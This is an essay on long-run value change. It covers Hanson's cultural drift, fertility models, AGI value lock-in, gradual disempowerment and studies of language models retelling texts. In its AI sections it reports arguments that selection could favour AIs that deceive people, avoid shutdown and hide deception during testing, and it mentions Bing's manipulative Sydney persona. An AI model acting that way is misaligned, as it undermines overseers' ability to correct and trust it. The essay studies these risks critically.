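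Tomasik thinks suffering plays an important part in rapid learning, so competitive minds may also need a lot of it. He is somewhat more hopeful about a future without such competition, but even there, people might run simulations full of suffering animals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) argues that space settlement would more likely increase total suffering than reduce it, even if human values guided the settlement. For someone who cares most about preventing suffering, a victory for Shulman's Eudaimonians would therefore be enough only if they also avoided creating miserable minds.

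Hanson neither praises nor condemns the future he describes. He thinks frontier colonists could find value, nobility and happiness in their hard lives, as people living near subsistence have through most of history. If they were conscious and glad to be alive, that would count for something, but it would not show that competition had produced the best available future. Hanson also says that whether such a world should repel or attract him depends on the realistic alternatives. A crowded galaxy of poor but contented settlers might be much worse than a galaxy of Eudaimonians but still better than an empty one or a small, permanent tyranny on Earth.

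## Has modern culture escaped selection, and is that better or worse?

Competition can eliminate good values only if groups with different values compete and some of them lose. Hanson thinks this has almost stopped happening to the norms that whole societies share. He expects that in the very long run selection will produce descendants who want descendants, but he worries that for the next few centuries it will be too weak to keep shared norms workable. He calls this problem cultural drift. Unlike random drift, it can have a steady direction. In a 2024 podcast interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of EP 235*), he defines drift as any change that comes neither from selection nor from a habit that earlier selection built into people, such as behaving differently in a crowd.

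Hanson calls a norm maladaptive if it makes a culture less likely to last and to have successors. A norm can be maladaptive even if it makes people happy, and adaptive even if it is cruel.

### How norms could escape selection

Hanson's *Fear Change* (2025) explains how technology can keep improving while norms get worse. Engineers can try out most inventions locally, as a baker can with a new oven, but nobody can test a new marriage law on one family. A shared norm faces selection only when whole communities grow or shrink because of it. One of Hanson's examples is the ban on selling organs. Almost every country except Iran enforces it, so if the ban is a mistake, few societies could show it.

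Companies have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Hanson told Ivan in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* that staff can vary some of their habits individually, but a company may require everyone to document work in the same way. Such rules improve mainly when companies with bad ones fail. Hanson says that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones. He also says that more of today's species descend from life in fragmented habitats, such as reefs and rivers, where species are small and numerous. He takes both as evidence that selection among whole units matters more than improvement within them. These analogies are loose, because people can adopt customs from other countries without leaving their own, whereas a species can't take a trait such as a wing from another species.

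Hanson thinks norms stay adaptive only if there are many cultures, selection among them is strong, and neither their circumstances nor the norms themselves change too fast. A simple model shows how these conditions interact. Suppose the norm that would best help a society last moves by v units a century, and selection removes a share k of the gap between that norm and the actual one. The gap then settles at

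lasting gap = v / k.

If circumstances change at a rate v of 1 and selection has a strength k of 0.2, the gap is 5 units. If circumstances start to change ten times as fast and selection becomes a tenth as strong, the gap eventually reaches 500, but after three centuries it is still only about 34. Losing variety also lowers k, because selection acts on differences between societies. If all societies held the same norm, the selection term in the Price equation would be zero even if half of them starved.

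Hanson thinks all these conditions were favourable in 1700. Most people lived in hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each. They were poor enough that a village with harmful customs might starve or lose its land to its neighbours. The world economy had been doubling about once every thousand years, and most people tried to live as their parents had.

Governments then turned peasants into nationals. In the late nineteenth century, for example, the French state pushed villagers into one language and one market. Hanson thinks this left the world with one or two hundred national cultures, whose elites have since merged into something close to a single culture. Rich, healthy and peaceful societies rarely disappear, so selection among them is weak. The economy now doubles in less than 20 years, and since about 1900, reformers and youth movements have tried to change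 norms on purpose. Respondents to Hanson's surveys thought the young won at least three-quarters of their cultural conflicts with the old.

Deliberately changing norms might help a society keep up with new circumstances, but only if the reforms that win tend to be adaptive. *Fear Change* concedes that poorer societies have copied the habits of richer ones, which is a form of selection. But Hanson doubts that competition among activists tests whether their reforms will help a society last. A campaign can win because its cause sounds just or its leaders are admired, and any harm may take a century to appear.

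### Low fertility

Hanson's main example of a maladaptive change is the fall in birth rates. More than half of all countries now have fewer than 2.1 births per woman, roughly the number needed to keep a population stable without migration. He blames several shared norms, including the expectations that people have children later in life and give each child a lot of attention.

He expects the world's population to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop within about 50 to 100 years. The second prediction relies on growth models, such as the one in Charles Jones's *The End of Economic Growth?*, in which people produce new ideas. If a population shrinks by 1% a year forever, all its future members together will live only as many years as a population of today's size would live in a century, so they might discover only a limited amount more.

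*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay Ivan wrote after the interview, calls this the weakest part of the argument. Jones himself says his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd thinks universities and research institutes have made innovation depend less on population size. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, but doubts it will come in time.

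It is also unclear whether weak selection explains low fertility. Low fertility could instead result from beliefs that spread because they bring prestige, as Richerson and Boyd describe, since people who postpone having children often gain more education and better jobs. On this view, cultural selection is strong, but it favours whatever brings individuals status. Hanson replies that selection among societies would once have corrected status markers that lowered fertility. Both explanations could be true, with prestige spreading the norm and weak selection among societies failing to stop it.

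The timing of the fall in fertility fits Hanson's account less well. French birth rates began to fall in the eighteenth century, when France still had many of the peasant cultures he describes. Birth rates have since fallen in countries as different as Iran, Italy and South Korea. This suggests shared causes, such as lower child mortality, longer schooling and contraception. Hanson can answer that these are the fast changes in circumstances that norms have failed to adapt to. But then low fertility would be weak evidence on whether activists and youth movements have made norms worse.

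### Will large families reverse the decline?

Low fertility might correct itself if children from large families tend to have large families too. Jason Collins and Lionel Page (2019) model this in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*. The United Nations forecasts they discuss assume that fertility in countries that have completed the shift to small families moves towards a fixed long-run average. Collins and Page instead assume that children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have more or fewer children. In their model, fertility tends to rise, and the world's population grows larger than the UN forecasts.

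The effect can be fast. Suppose women have 1.7 children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3. A child chosen at random comes from a family of about 2.7 children on average, because large families contribute more children. If the next generation inherits a fifth of the difference between 2.7 and 1.7, its average will be 1.9. With the same spread and rate of inheritance, fertility would pass 2.1 in the third generation.

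Samuel Arenberg and colleagues (2022) disagree in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, arguing that parents with high fertility may still produce too few children who want large families for the population to grow. Suppose some couples have 3 children and the rest have 1.5. If 40% of the children from large families have small ones, and 5% of the children from small families have large ones, the average settles at 1.97 children per couple. Selection has raised fertility, but the population still shrinks by about 1.7% each generation.

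They also point out that fertility is falling even in groups that have many children, and has already dropped below replacement in some of them. In Price equation terms, Collins and Page focus on selection, while Arenberg and colleagues focus on what can go wrong in transmission.

The disagreement is therefore about how reliably a preference for large families passes to children, and whether the fertility of each kind of family stays the same. Genes also matter, because a woman who leaves a strict church may give up its teaching on family size but keeps any genes that incline her to want children. Genetic selection could therefore continue even if every religious group lost most of its young people. But the effect of those genes might change if housing, work or contraception changed.

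Hanson's two main examples of groups that maintain high fertility and retain their children are the Amish and the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania puts the Amish population of North America at about 178,000 in 2000 and 411,000 in 2025, which means it doubles about every 21 years. According to the center, 85% or more of young Amish people eventually join the church. Hanson says the Amish have doubled at about this rate for over a century, and that they would dominate the world if they kept doubling for another couple of centuries.

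At that rate, there would be about 330 million Amish in two centuries, roughly the present population of the United States. It would take nearly three centuries for them to match the world's present population. The table below shows how much this growth depends on family size and the share of children who stay. It assumes that generations last 28 years, nobody joins from outside, and everyone who stays marries and has the stated number of children.

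| Children per couple | Share who stay | Growth per generation | Doubling time | Time from 411,000 to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85% | × 2.55 | 21 years | about 300 years |
| 6 | 60% | × 1.8 | 33 years | about 470 years |
| 4 | 85% | × 1.7 | 37 years | about 520 years |
| 4 | 60% | × 1.2 | 106 years | about 1,500 years |
| 3 | 60% | × 0.9 | shrinks | never |

The first row is close to the present growth rate. That rate would be hard to sustain, because a group of hundreds of millions could not live as the Amish do now, mostly in the countryside of a rich country that buys their goods and defends their land. Many would have to take up other work, perhaps in cities, where family size and the share who stay in the group might fall. But even at the fourth row's rate, the group would become dominant in less time than has passed since the fall of Rome.

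Ivan suggests that this could go on indefinitely without destroying the wider culture. Religious families would keep having many children, and some of those children would become secular, making up for the children secular people didn't have. Similarly, for centuries more people died in cities than were born there, and migrants from the countryside made up the difference. Ivan's essay says that, by some counts, about a tenth of Americans descend from the Puritans of the *Mayflower*, but few of them live like Puritans.

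Hanson replies that people who leave strict sects need a large, attractive society to join. As the rich culture shrinks, a smaller share of leavers may join it, and leaving a strict sect doesn't automatically turn people into scientists or democrats. Hanson's reply is plausible after a collapse. Until then, a growing sect with a constant rate of leaving would supply more leavers each generation, so the rich culture might never shrink enough for the reply to apply.

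### Maladaptive does not mean bad

If the Amish did replace today's secular societies, it would be odd to call this a failure of selection. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a critical post on Hanson's 2024 talk, observes that a healthy evolutionary process should replace less adaptive cultures with more adaptive ones. The losses Hanson mentions, such as liberty and innovation, are losses by the standards of the culture that is dying out.

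Hanson accepts this. He replied that people who value their culture have reason to care about its survival, just as Romans who loved theirs had reason to resist its replacement by a Christian one. He means the outside view to show them the danger, not to supply their values. He expects democracy, gender equality and open inquiry to be at risk, and he cares most about open inquiry. He adds that any aim someone has for their distant descendants requires adaptive behaviour, since a lineage that dies out achieves nothing further.

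That gives people who care about the far future a reason to avoid extinction, but not to adopt whatever norms are most adaptive. If a society could last longer only by bringing back slavery, its members might reasonably prefer a shorter future. Hanson's argument is more useful as a warning about norms that come in packages. A society that values open inquiry but has 1.2 children per couple may lose its open inquiry because of its low birth rate, even though the two aren't necessarily connected.

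Most people who have lived under weak selection have also benefited greatly from it. Average life expectancy worldwide has risen from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73, and adult literacy from about a fifth to nearly nine-tenths. Hanson does not dispute this progress, but he thinks it comes mainly from technology and business, which still adapt well, and that wealth and peace are among the reasons bad norms now survive. The selection that kept peasant norms adaptive worked through famine, disease and war, and a village's children could starve because of customs they had not chosen.

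His reply does not fully explain the improvement, because better norms produced some of it. Sending girls to school, for example, helps to reduce child mortality as well as fertility. People who count only the effect on fertility will conclude that the norm is maladaptive, when it is partly responsible for one of the largest gains in human welfare. But he is right that present welfare is weak evidence about whether a culture will last, since a culture may live well for decades by using up what it inherited.

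### Can problem-solving replace selection?

Critics also argue that people can now learn from mistakes without whole cultures dying. Scientists can develop a vaccine during an epidemic, so nobody has to wait for societies that dislike vaccines to die out. Governments might similarly correct bad norms once they understood the damage.

In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), Hanson gives an evolutionary reason for doubt. He treats reasoning as one of many abilities that people acquired through culture. Cultural evolution plausibly led people to use each ability for the choices it helps them judge well, and to copy others on the rest. Norms that people treat as unconditional are especially hard to judge, so people probably copy them. They would then use reasoning mostly to justify those norms afterwards.

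Hanson also points to failures in practice. Managers can hire and fire people and can make fortunes by repairing a company's culture. Yet Jim Rutt, who had twice turned companies around, guessed on The Jim Rutt Show that only about a third of such attempts succeed. China's leaders know that low fertility is a problem and have far more power than most governments, but Hanson thinks their measures are much too small to solve it.

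These examples show that changing norms on purpose is difficult, but they don't show that it is impossible. Birth rates are a hard case because recovery would require millions of couples to make large sacrifices. Campaigns against smoking and drunk driving have changed habits that once seemed normal, and people could check the results within a few years. Deliberate correction should work best where harm is quick and measurable, and worst for norms that take generations to show their effects or that change what people count as harm. For example, a society that has stopped valuing free discussion may not see the loss of it as a problem.

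### Is the world really one culture?

The claim about variety is the hardest part of Hanson's argument to check. When Ivan asked for a measure of variety, Hanson replied that the difficulty is how to weigh different kinds. He dismisses differences in food, clothes and holidays as shallow because they hardly affect which groups grow. He says that even if the world had ten deeply different cultures, that would be far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures.

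But the number of cultures is a poor measure of the variety available for selection. Neighbouring villages in 1700 often shared a religion, a language and most of their marriage customs, so a thousand of them might have provided little variety. Today, women in South Korea have fewer than one child on average, while women in Chad have about six. The World Values Survey shows that norms about obedience and homosexuality also moved further apart between countries over recent decades. Ivan adds that religious and conservative people tend to have more children than others in the same country.

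The American retreat from international institutions, the rise of China and the splitting of the internet into separate networks could further increase cultural variety. Hanson replies that members of online communities still live under the same laws, which limits how differently they can marry, work or bring up children. His argument is stronger for educated elites than for everyone else, because a diplomat in Seoul and one in Stockholm may well share more norms with each other than either shares with a farmer in Chad. Elite norms matter because elites write laws and others copy them, but similarity within a small elite doesn't make the rest of the world uniform.

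### Wandering, then replacement

Selection continues even if Hanson is right. Opinions still compete for attention and people still compete for status, so individual norms can spread quickly. But the selection that removes societies whose norms don't work has weakened. Present values can therefore change more freely in ways that don't help them last, and some of those changes may be moral improvements.

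This freedom from selection may be temporary. According to Hanson, differences in birth rates are one of the strongest remaining forms of selection among cultures, and they take centuries to have much effect. People could spend those centuries debating and revising their values while a few small groups kept doubling in size. The values of the far future might then come mostly from those groups, whatever the majority had decided. This change would happen without a war or coup, so preventing sudden lock-in would not prevent it.

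Hanson compares this to the rise of Christianity, whose followers he says doubled every 20 years for three centuries. The comparison is imperfect, since the sociologist Rodney Stark attributes much of that growth to conversion through friends and relatives. Unlike a religion that grows by keeping its members' children, one that grows by conversion has to appeal to outsiders and may adopt many of their ideas.

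Replacement would not settle the matter permanently either. Hanson expects the Amish or Haredim to grow rich, trade widely, merge into a new monoculture and then decline too, and he thinks such cycles will continue until people find a way to stop them. If so, the values of any one period would have little influence after several cycles.

Which group takes over first may depend on historical accidents. The Amish began in a 1693 dispute among Swiss and Alsatian Anabaptists, when Jakob Ammann demanded strict shunning of expelled church members. Shunning may be one reason so few Amish children leave today, and it might help the Amish outlast the societies around them, which Ammann could not have foreseen.

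## Would advanced AI speed up value change or stop it?

Even at their present rate of growth, the Amish would need about three centuries to outnumber everyone else. Advanced AI could invalidate any forecast that far ahead. Some writers expect it to let people make their values permanent, perhaps within decades. Others expect it to make culture change faster, and in directions that depend less and less on what people want.

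### How AGI could keep values the same

Values change partly because people copy them imperfectly, and because founders die and can no longer explain what they meant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could remove these sources of change. MacAskill's Forethought essay illustrates their argument with a dominant world power that wants to keep one constitution forever.

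The government first trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then builds its army and police from AI systems and robots that obey the constitution and consult this AGI in doubtful cases. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, in several places. Other AGIs may change as they learn on the job, so the government regularly reloads the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. Two rival countries could make a permanent treaty in the same way if each could verify the goals of the other's AI systems.

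Digital copying is far more reliable than teaching. Suppose a government keeps three copies of an AI's weights, and by the next check one digit in a million has flipped at random in each. If it restores every digit to the value that at least two copies share, only about three digits in a trillion will be wrong.

Keeping copies in different places also protects against accidents. If each of five sites has a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and the government rebuilds lost sites annually, the chance that all five are destroyed in the same year at least once in a million years is about 1 in 10,000. That assumes the sites fail independently. With an additional 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a war that destroys all five, the system would last only about 100,000 years on average.

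A government could preserve an AGI's weights exactly and still preserve the wrong goals. The argument for lock-in is simplest for an AGI that keeps its goals separate from its knowledge, so that it can learn without changing what it wants. Today's systems don't separate them, because training adjusts the same weights for both. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that AGIs trained like today's most capable models could learn goals that conflict with human interests, and could deceive people to get higher rewards.

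The original AGI may also face situations its training didn't cover. If it was trained before digital minds existed, for example, it may have no settled view on whether they count as citizens. The government could accept whatever answer it gives, which could still produce lock-in, even if the answer is foolish. Or the government could let newer systems interpret the constitution, which would let values change again.

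### Fewer deaths, inventions and rivals

MacAskill describes several other developments that could each remove a cause of change. Each also depends on further assumptions.

| Development | Cause of change it would remove | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Very long lives, biological or digital | The deaths of rulers | Rulers keep both their power and their values |
| Designed successors | Children who reject their parents' values | Designers can set values reliably and choose to copy their own |
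| Strong self-modification | People changing their minds | People want fixed beliefs and never reverse the change |
| Technological maturity | Disruptive inventions | Useful invention has a limit, and civilisation gets close to it |
| One dominant power | Pressure from rivals | The power neither splits nor chooses to open up |
| Strong defence | Conquest | Defence stays easier than attack as technology improves |

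MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, police and army with the copies. Such a regime would not have ended with his death. But the copies would have been as unwilling to share power as he was, so Stalin might have been safer with AI officials who only wanted to serve him.

A dictator who could design subjects who never wanted to rebel would not need to watch them. Designing successors could also lock in values without a dictator, if most parents chose children who agreed with them.

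If people could modify their own psychology, competition for status could lead to lock-in. MacAskill suggests that a religious zealot might make himself permanently certain of his faith, or that a community might expect its members to give themselves an unshakeable horror of some opposing view. If people admired whoever was most committed, many might give up the ability to change their minds, even though nobody had planned to fix the community's values.

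Strong defence would matter most in space. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, at close to the speed of light, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. If settlers could hold their star systems against any attacker, the first allocation might last indefinitely, whether the systems went to whoever arrived first or to the highest bidder. Permanent borders would not by themselves preserve values. People in each system could still change their minds, and conquest would no longer eliminate societies whose norms worked badly.

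MacAskill thinks these developments could arrive within years or decades of each other because he expects AGI to cause an explosion of technological progress. If progress is slower, the first rulers to get some of these tools will still face deaths, inventions or rivals that the missing tools would have prevented.

### A culture that no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different danger, in which institutions keep changing but people lose their influence over them. Economies, states and cultures now give people much of what they want, partly because these systems depend on people. In the United States, wages account for about 60% of national income and consumer spending for about 70%. Governments also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore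 them.

If AI systems did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and staffed the army, states would depend less on their citizens. This could happen without any AI plotting against people, because companies and ministries would replace people when AI was cheaper or more effective, and those that refused would fall behind. People might grow richer for a while from investments or state benefits, even as they made a smaller share of decisions. The usual remedies could make the problem worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state when it no longer needed their work or taxes.

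Ideas have always needed human minds to spread. Harmful ideas can spread, but an ideology that ruins its community eventually loses the people who would have passed it on. Kulveit and colleagues call this a kind of guardrail, and they worry that AI could remove it by creating, choosing and repeating ideas without human help.

Suppose an ideology halves the number of children its followers have. If beliefs passed only from parents to children, the ratio of followers to non-followers would halve every 25-year generation. If AI systems also converted enough people to raise that ratio by 5% a year, the net effect would be growth of about 70% a generation. Human missionaries could do the same for a time, but there would be fewer of them as the population shrank, while AI systems could continue even after most of the people had gone.

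AI systems would also favour ideas that are easy for them to understand and repeat. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, so the persona entered the training data of later models. Some of these models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, would behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues see this as an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily. People also spread the story for their own amusement, so it is only a partial example.

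AI could speed up selection as well. A norm with a 10% advantage per round of copying would take about 2,400 years to go from 1% to 99% if it passed from parents to children, but about three months if AI systems copied each other once a day. People's own values would not change that quickly, but the stories and advice they received might. People would also have less time to learn to resist harmful ideas, just as many gradually learned to recognise spam email.

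Human culture might still flourish in a small part of such a world. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures have little influence over the states they live in.

The guardrail may never have been very strong. Slave societies survived for centuries while treating many of their members terribly, and Hanson thinks selection among whole cultures had weakened before chatbots existed. AI might therefore remove less protection than the argument suggests. *Gradual Disempowerment* is more convincing on the economy and the state than on culture, because there it identifies specific things that companies and governments need from people.

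*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Mass unemployment, for instance, might lead voters to restrict AI while they still could. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion against such restrictions. Voters' success would therefore depend partly on how early they noticed the danger.

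### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution could also act on AI systems. They vary, developers build new ones from old ones, and some have more successors than others. He expected competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that needed little supervision. The most successful might be those that deceived people when it was useful, gathered resources and avoided being switched off. Animals often cooperate with relatives or with partners who can return a favour, but AI systems would not be closely related to people and would eventually have little to gain from cooperating with them.

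The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development looks more like domestication than natural selection. Dog breeders chose which animals would reproduce and often preferred gentle ones. Customers and developers could similarly choose obedient AI systems, even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they began to reproduce without human supervision.

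Their reply shows that competition doesn't have to favour selfish AI. But breeders can select only for traits they can detect, and a deceptive system may look as obedient as an honest one during testing. Customers may also feel forced to choose a riskier system if their rivals gain an advantage from using it. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on how well people can inspect AI systems and how free they are to reject bad ones despite competition.

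### When language models retell texts

Researchers can already study how language models, the systems behind chatbots, change what they pass on. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a text and told it to rephrase it, continue it or write something inspired by it. Each output then went to a fresh copy of the same model with the same instruction. The main experiment ran five chains of 50 steps for each combination of six models, 20 human-written texts and three tasks, or 1,800 chains in all.

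They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were at each step, and fitted a straight line to predict the final value of each property from its initial value:

final value = I + s × initial value.

If s lies between 0 and 1, repeating the process leads towards an attractor at I / (1 − s). The strength of the attraction is 1 − s. For example, suppose positivity is measured from −1 to 1, I is 0.3 and s is 0.25. After one step, a text that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.5, and one that starts at −0.8 moves to 0.1. With further steps, both approach 0.4.

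By this measure, every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero, and attraction was stronger when the instructions left the model more freedom. Different models often had different attractors. GPT-3.5 made texts shorter, while GPT-4o-mini made them longer. Testing a model after only one step could be misleading. In one task, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first step but much more toxic after nine.

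A straight line can give at most one stable attractor, so this method would miss cases with several. The positivity of texts from two Llama models did split into two clusters, which suggests the starting text may sometimes have had a lasting effect.

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) reports a later experiment that ran 100 chains of 100 steps with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each chain started from a 195-word news article about library repairs, with 26 details such as names, dates, votes and quotations. On average, only 8.8 details survived. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, and asking the model to rewrite the last version for a human reader recovered almost none of the lost details. Names and places survived better than quotations, sources and expressions of doubt.

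Other chains of AI retellings started with texts that differed in certainty, emotion and balance, and the texts converged on a moderately confident, unemotional and analytical style. Human retellings often favour emotional material, so AI may redirect cultural change as well as speed it up. When a text contained several arguments, the strong ones survived and weaker but valid ones tended to disappear. This could hinder moral reform, since reformers often start with arguments that most people find weak. Readers rated the final texts as more credible and polished, but remembered fewer facts from them and found them less balanced.

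Ghafouri and Ferrara told each model to share the important parts of the message, so some loss of detail was predictable. The instruction explains the change in tone less well. Using one model throughout may also exaggerate the convergence, because real-world information passes through several models and people who can check the original.

### When chatbots learn from the people they influence

A chatbot may learn opinions from its users and then repeat them to those users as if they were independent advice. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this. In each round, users gather evidence and tell an AI what they think, and the AI combines their views and reports the result. The users don't realise that the report partly repeats their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice.

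Suppose there are N − 1 users. The AI gives each user's confidence a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's confidence a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Each time confidence passes from the users to the AI and back, the loop multiplies it by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If the multiplier is above 1, repeated opinions grow exponentially and overwhelm new evidence, so early errors become permanent. Below 1, repeated opinions lose influence and the group finds the truth. With 100 users, the multiplier reaches 1 when both weights are 0.1. At a multiplier of 1.1, the weight of an early opinion grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 loops, while at 0.9 it shrinks to almost nothing.

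A chatbot with millions of users need not lock in false beliefs. If the AI averages their opinions instead of treating each as independent evidence, λ₁ is about 1 / (N − 1), and the multiplier is λ₂. Lock-in then requires users to trust the AI more than themselves. The group may also end up only slightly wrong, because the random errors of many users mostly cancel out. Prejudices that most users share would not cancel out, and they are the more worrying case for moral beliefs.

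Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 agents and an authority, all played by GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents debated four topics from an online forum, including whether falling population is good for future generations. They treated the authority as an expert, although it learned its opinions from them. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. In one case, the agents started in two opposing camps, but after 200 rounds nearly all of them held the same extreme view. The simulation is poor evidence about how people would behave, because the agents had no new evidence to consider and the experimenters had told them how much to trust the authority.

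The team examined 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models over a year. To measure the variety of concepts in these conversations, they arranged the concepts in a tree and measured how far apart two randomly chosen ones lay. The variety of concepts about morality, politics and religion fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three of the site's version changes that the team could test. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety suggested a loss after updates, but only two of the losses were statistically significant.

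The timing fits a feedback loop, but such a loop does not easily explain the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People may also have used the new versions for different tasks. The data consist of messages people typed and do not directly show what they believed. A teacher who sends 20 messages about one ethics essay has not necessarily become more narrow-minded. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and are not sure why variety fell.

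### Is people's writing becoming more alike?

Experiments on creative writing have given clearer results. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises a study by Doshi and Hauser in which people who received story ideas from a model wrote better but more similar stories. It also reports that Sourati and colleagues analysed how models affected 880,000 texts and found that the core content was unchanged but the style was simpler and more uniform.

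Similar changes have appeared in academic writing. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that traces of authors' native languages are weaker in research abstracts written since language models became common. When one model rewrote all the abstracts, the traces weakened further. The study treats this further weakening as an upper limit on the present effect, since many researchers use models selectively or not at all. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) cites conflicting findings on vocabulary. In one comparison, people used more varied words than models, and in another, models used more varied words than students.

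Similarity over time is also hard to measure. An earlier study of Reddit reported that conservatives' comments became unexpectedly similar after late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. It used a model to turn each comment into a list of numbers, then measured how closely the lists matched. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined the 6.06 million comments and found that this method rates long comments as more alike than short ones, regardless of content.

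Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. Their measured similarity therefore fell and then levelled off, which looked like a break in the trend. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, they still got 81% of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals. After they corrected for length, the difference disappeared. The two groups had become more alike between 2019 and 2022, but they stopped converging before ChatGPT's release. Length also fully explained an apparent loss of variety in answers on Stack Exchange, a set of question-and-answer sites.

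People can start to write more alike without their values becoming more alike. A socialist and a libertarian can polish their essays with the same chatbot and still hold opposing political values. The writing studies are therefore only indirect evidence on whether AI is narrowing the range of values.

### Fast change followed by a stop

AI could speed up value change first and stop it later. Suppose a norm has 10% support, and AI-written stories and advice raise that to 60% over 20 years. If a government then makes the majority's view permanent, it will lock in the new norm. Without AI's influence, it would have locked in the opposite one. The faster values change, the more the outcome depends on when somebody gains the power to stop the change.

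AI could also make value change depend more on chance. If most people took moral advice from five models, the effective number of teachers would be closer to five than to eight billion. One company's unusual training data could then shift the values of hundreds of millions of people. Personalised chatbots might prevent this by giving each person different advice, but they could also trap people in their existing opinions.

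The direction of change would depend heavily on AI developers. Folktales drift towards versions that suit human memory, which changes very slowly. Further training can change what a language model's retellings drift towards (its attractors), so a company could shift them with its next release. A trend in today's models may end when companies replace them, unless the new models learn the same habits from text that the old ones wrote. A chain of 100 retellings by one unchanging model cannot test whether a trend would survive that replacement.

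Qiu and colleagues propose an experiment in which a browser extension alters chatbot answers for randomly chosen users. Researchers could compare those users' opinions with other users' over several months. If opinions converged only in the group whose chatbots repeated popular views, that would be much stronger evidence of a feedback loop than changes in what people type.

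## Can harmful value change be prevented without lock-in?

A government strong enough to stop AI companies from reshaping people's values would also be strong enough to reshape them itself. More generally, when competition drives a slow change that nobody wants, people can seldom stop it without giving someone power over it, and that power may outlast the danger.

### Three ways to hold competition back

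Assadi describes three conditions under which people might choose their future instead of leaving it to competition: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong advantage of defence over attack.

A world government could ban practices that help whoever adopts them but have long-run effects that almost nobody wants. No state has ever ruled the whole world, but the largest political units have grown from bands of foragers to superpowers, and countries might go further by handing power to a shared body. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries use nuclear power and withholds this help from any it finds trying to build weapons. Assadi says that if bodies like this could use force against states that defied them, they would become a world government.

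One country might also conquer the others. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take China or the United States from about 15% to, say, 95%. If the ratio of the country's output to everyone else's grew by the same factor as Britain's did, its share would reach only about 76%. Even a coalition with 5% of world output might be able to hold out if it had nuclear weapons.

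Coordination can work without a ruler. Assadi takes an example from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places, and each boat moved one spot along every day. The fishers did all the monitoring themselves. Countries have also limited CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, without a world government. But these were fairly easy cases. A fisher could see who was in his spot, and a cheat gained a few days' catch rather than a permanent advantage.

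Rivals with more at stake often hide their strength, and they can't guarantee that they'll keep an agreement later. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war, so they give it 60% of the disputed land to avoid fighting. That country is now stronger and may demand the rest. Proposed remedies include having both sides deposit money that they lose if they break the agreement, and having them build "treaty bots" together that would enforce it automatically.

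A programming contest in 2015 showed how hard it would be to trust a jointly built machine. Contestants had to write innocent-looking code for inspecting nuclear warheads before a country dismantled them. The winning program could mistake an object with very little fissile material for a real weapon. A country could have used it to get credit for destroying warheads that it had kept.

If defenders had the advantage, groups could keep their values without any agreement. Farmers could not reach the Andaman Islands before long sea voyages became possible, so the foragers there could keep their way of life. Distance might protect settlers in space too, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. But people with uncompetitive values would have to survive until then, perhaps by giving up present consumption for benefits in the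 far future.

### How likely is it that all three will be missing?

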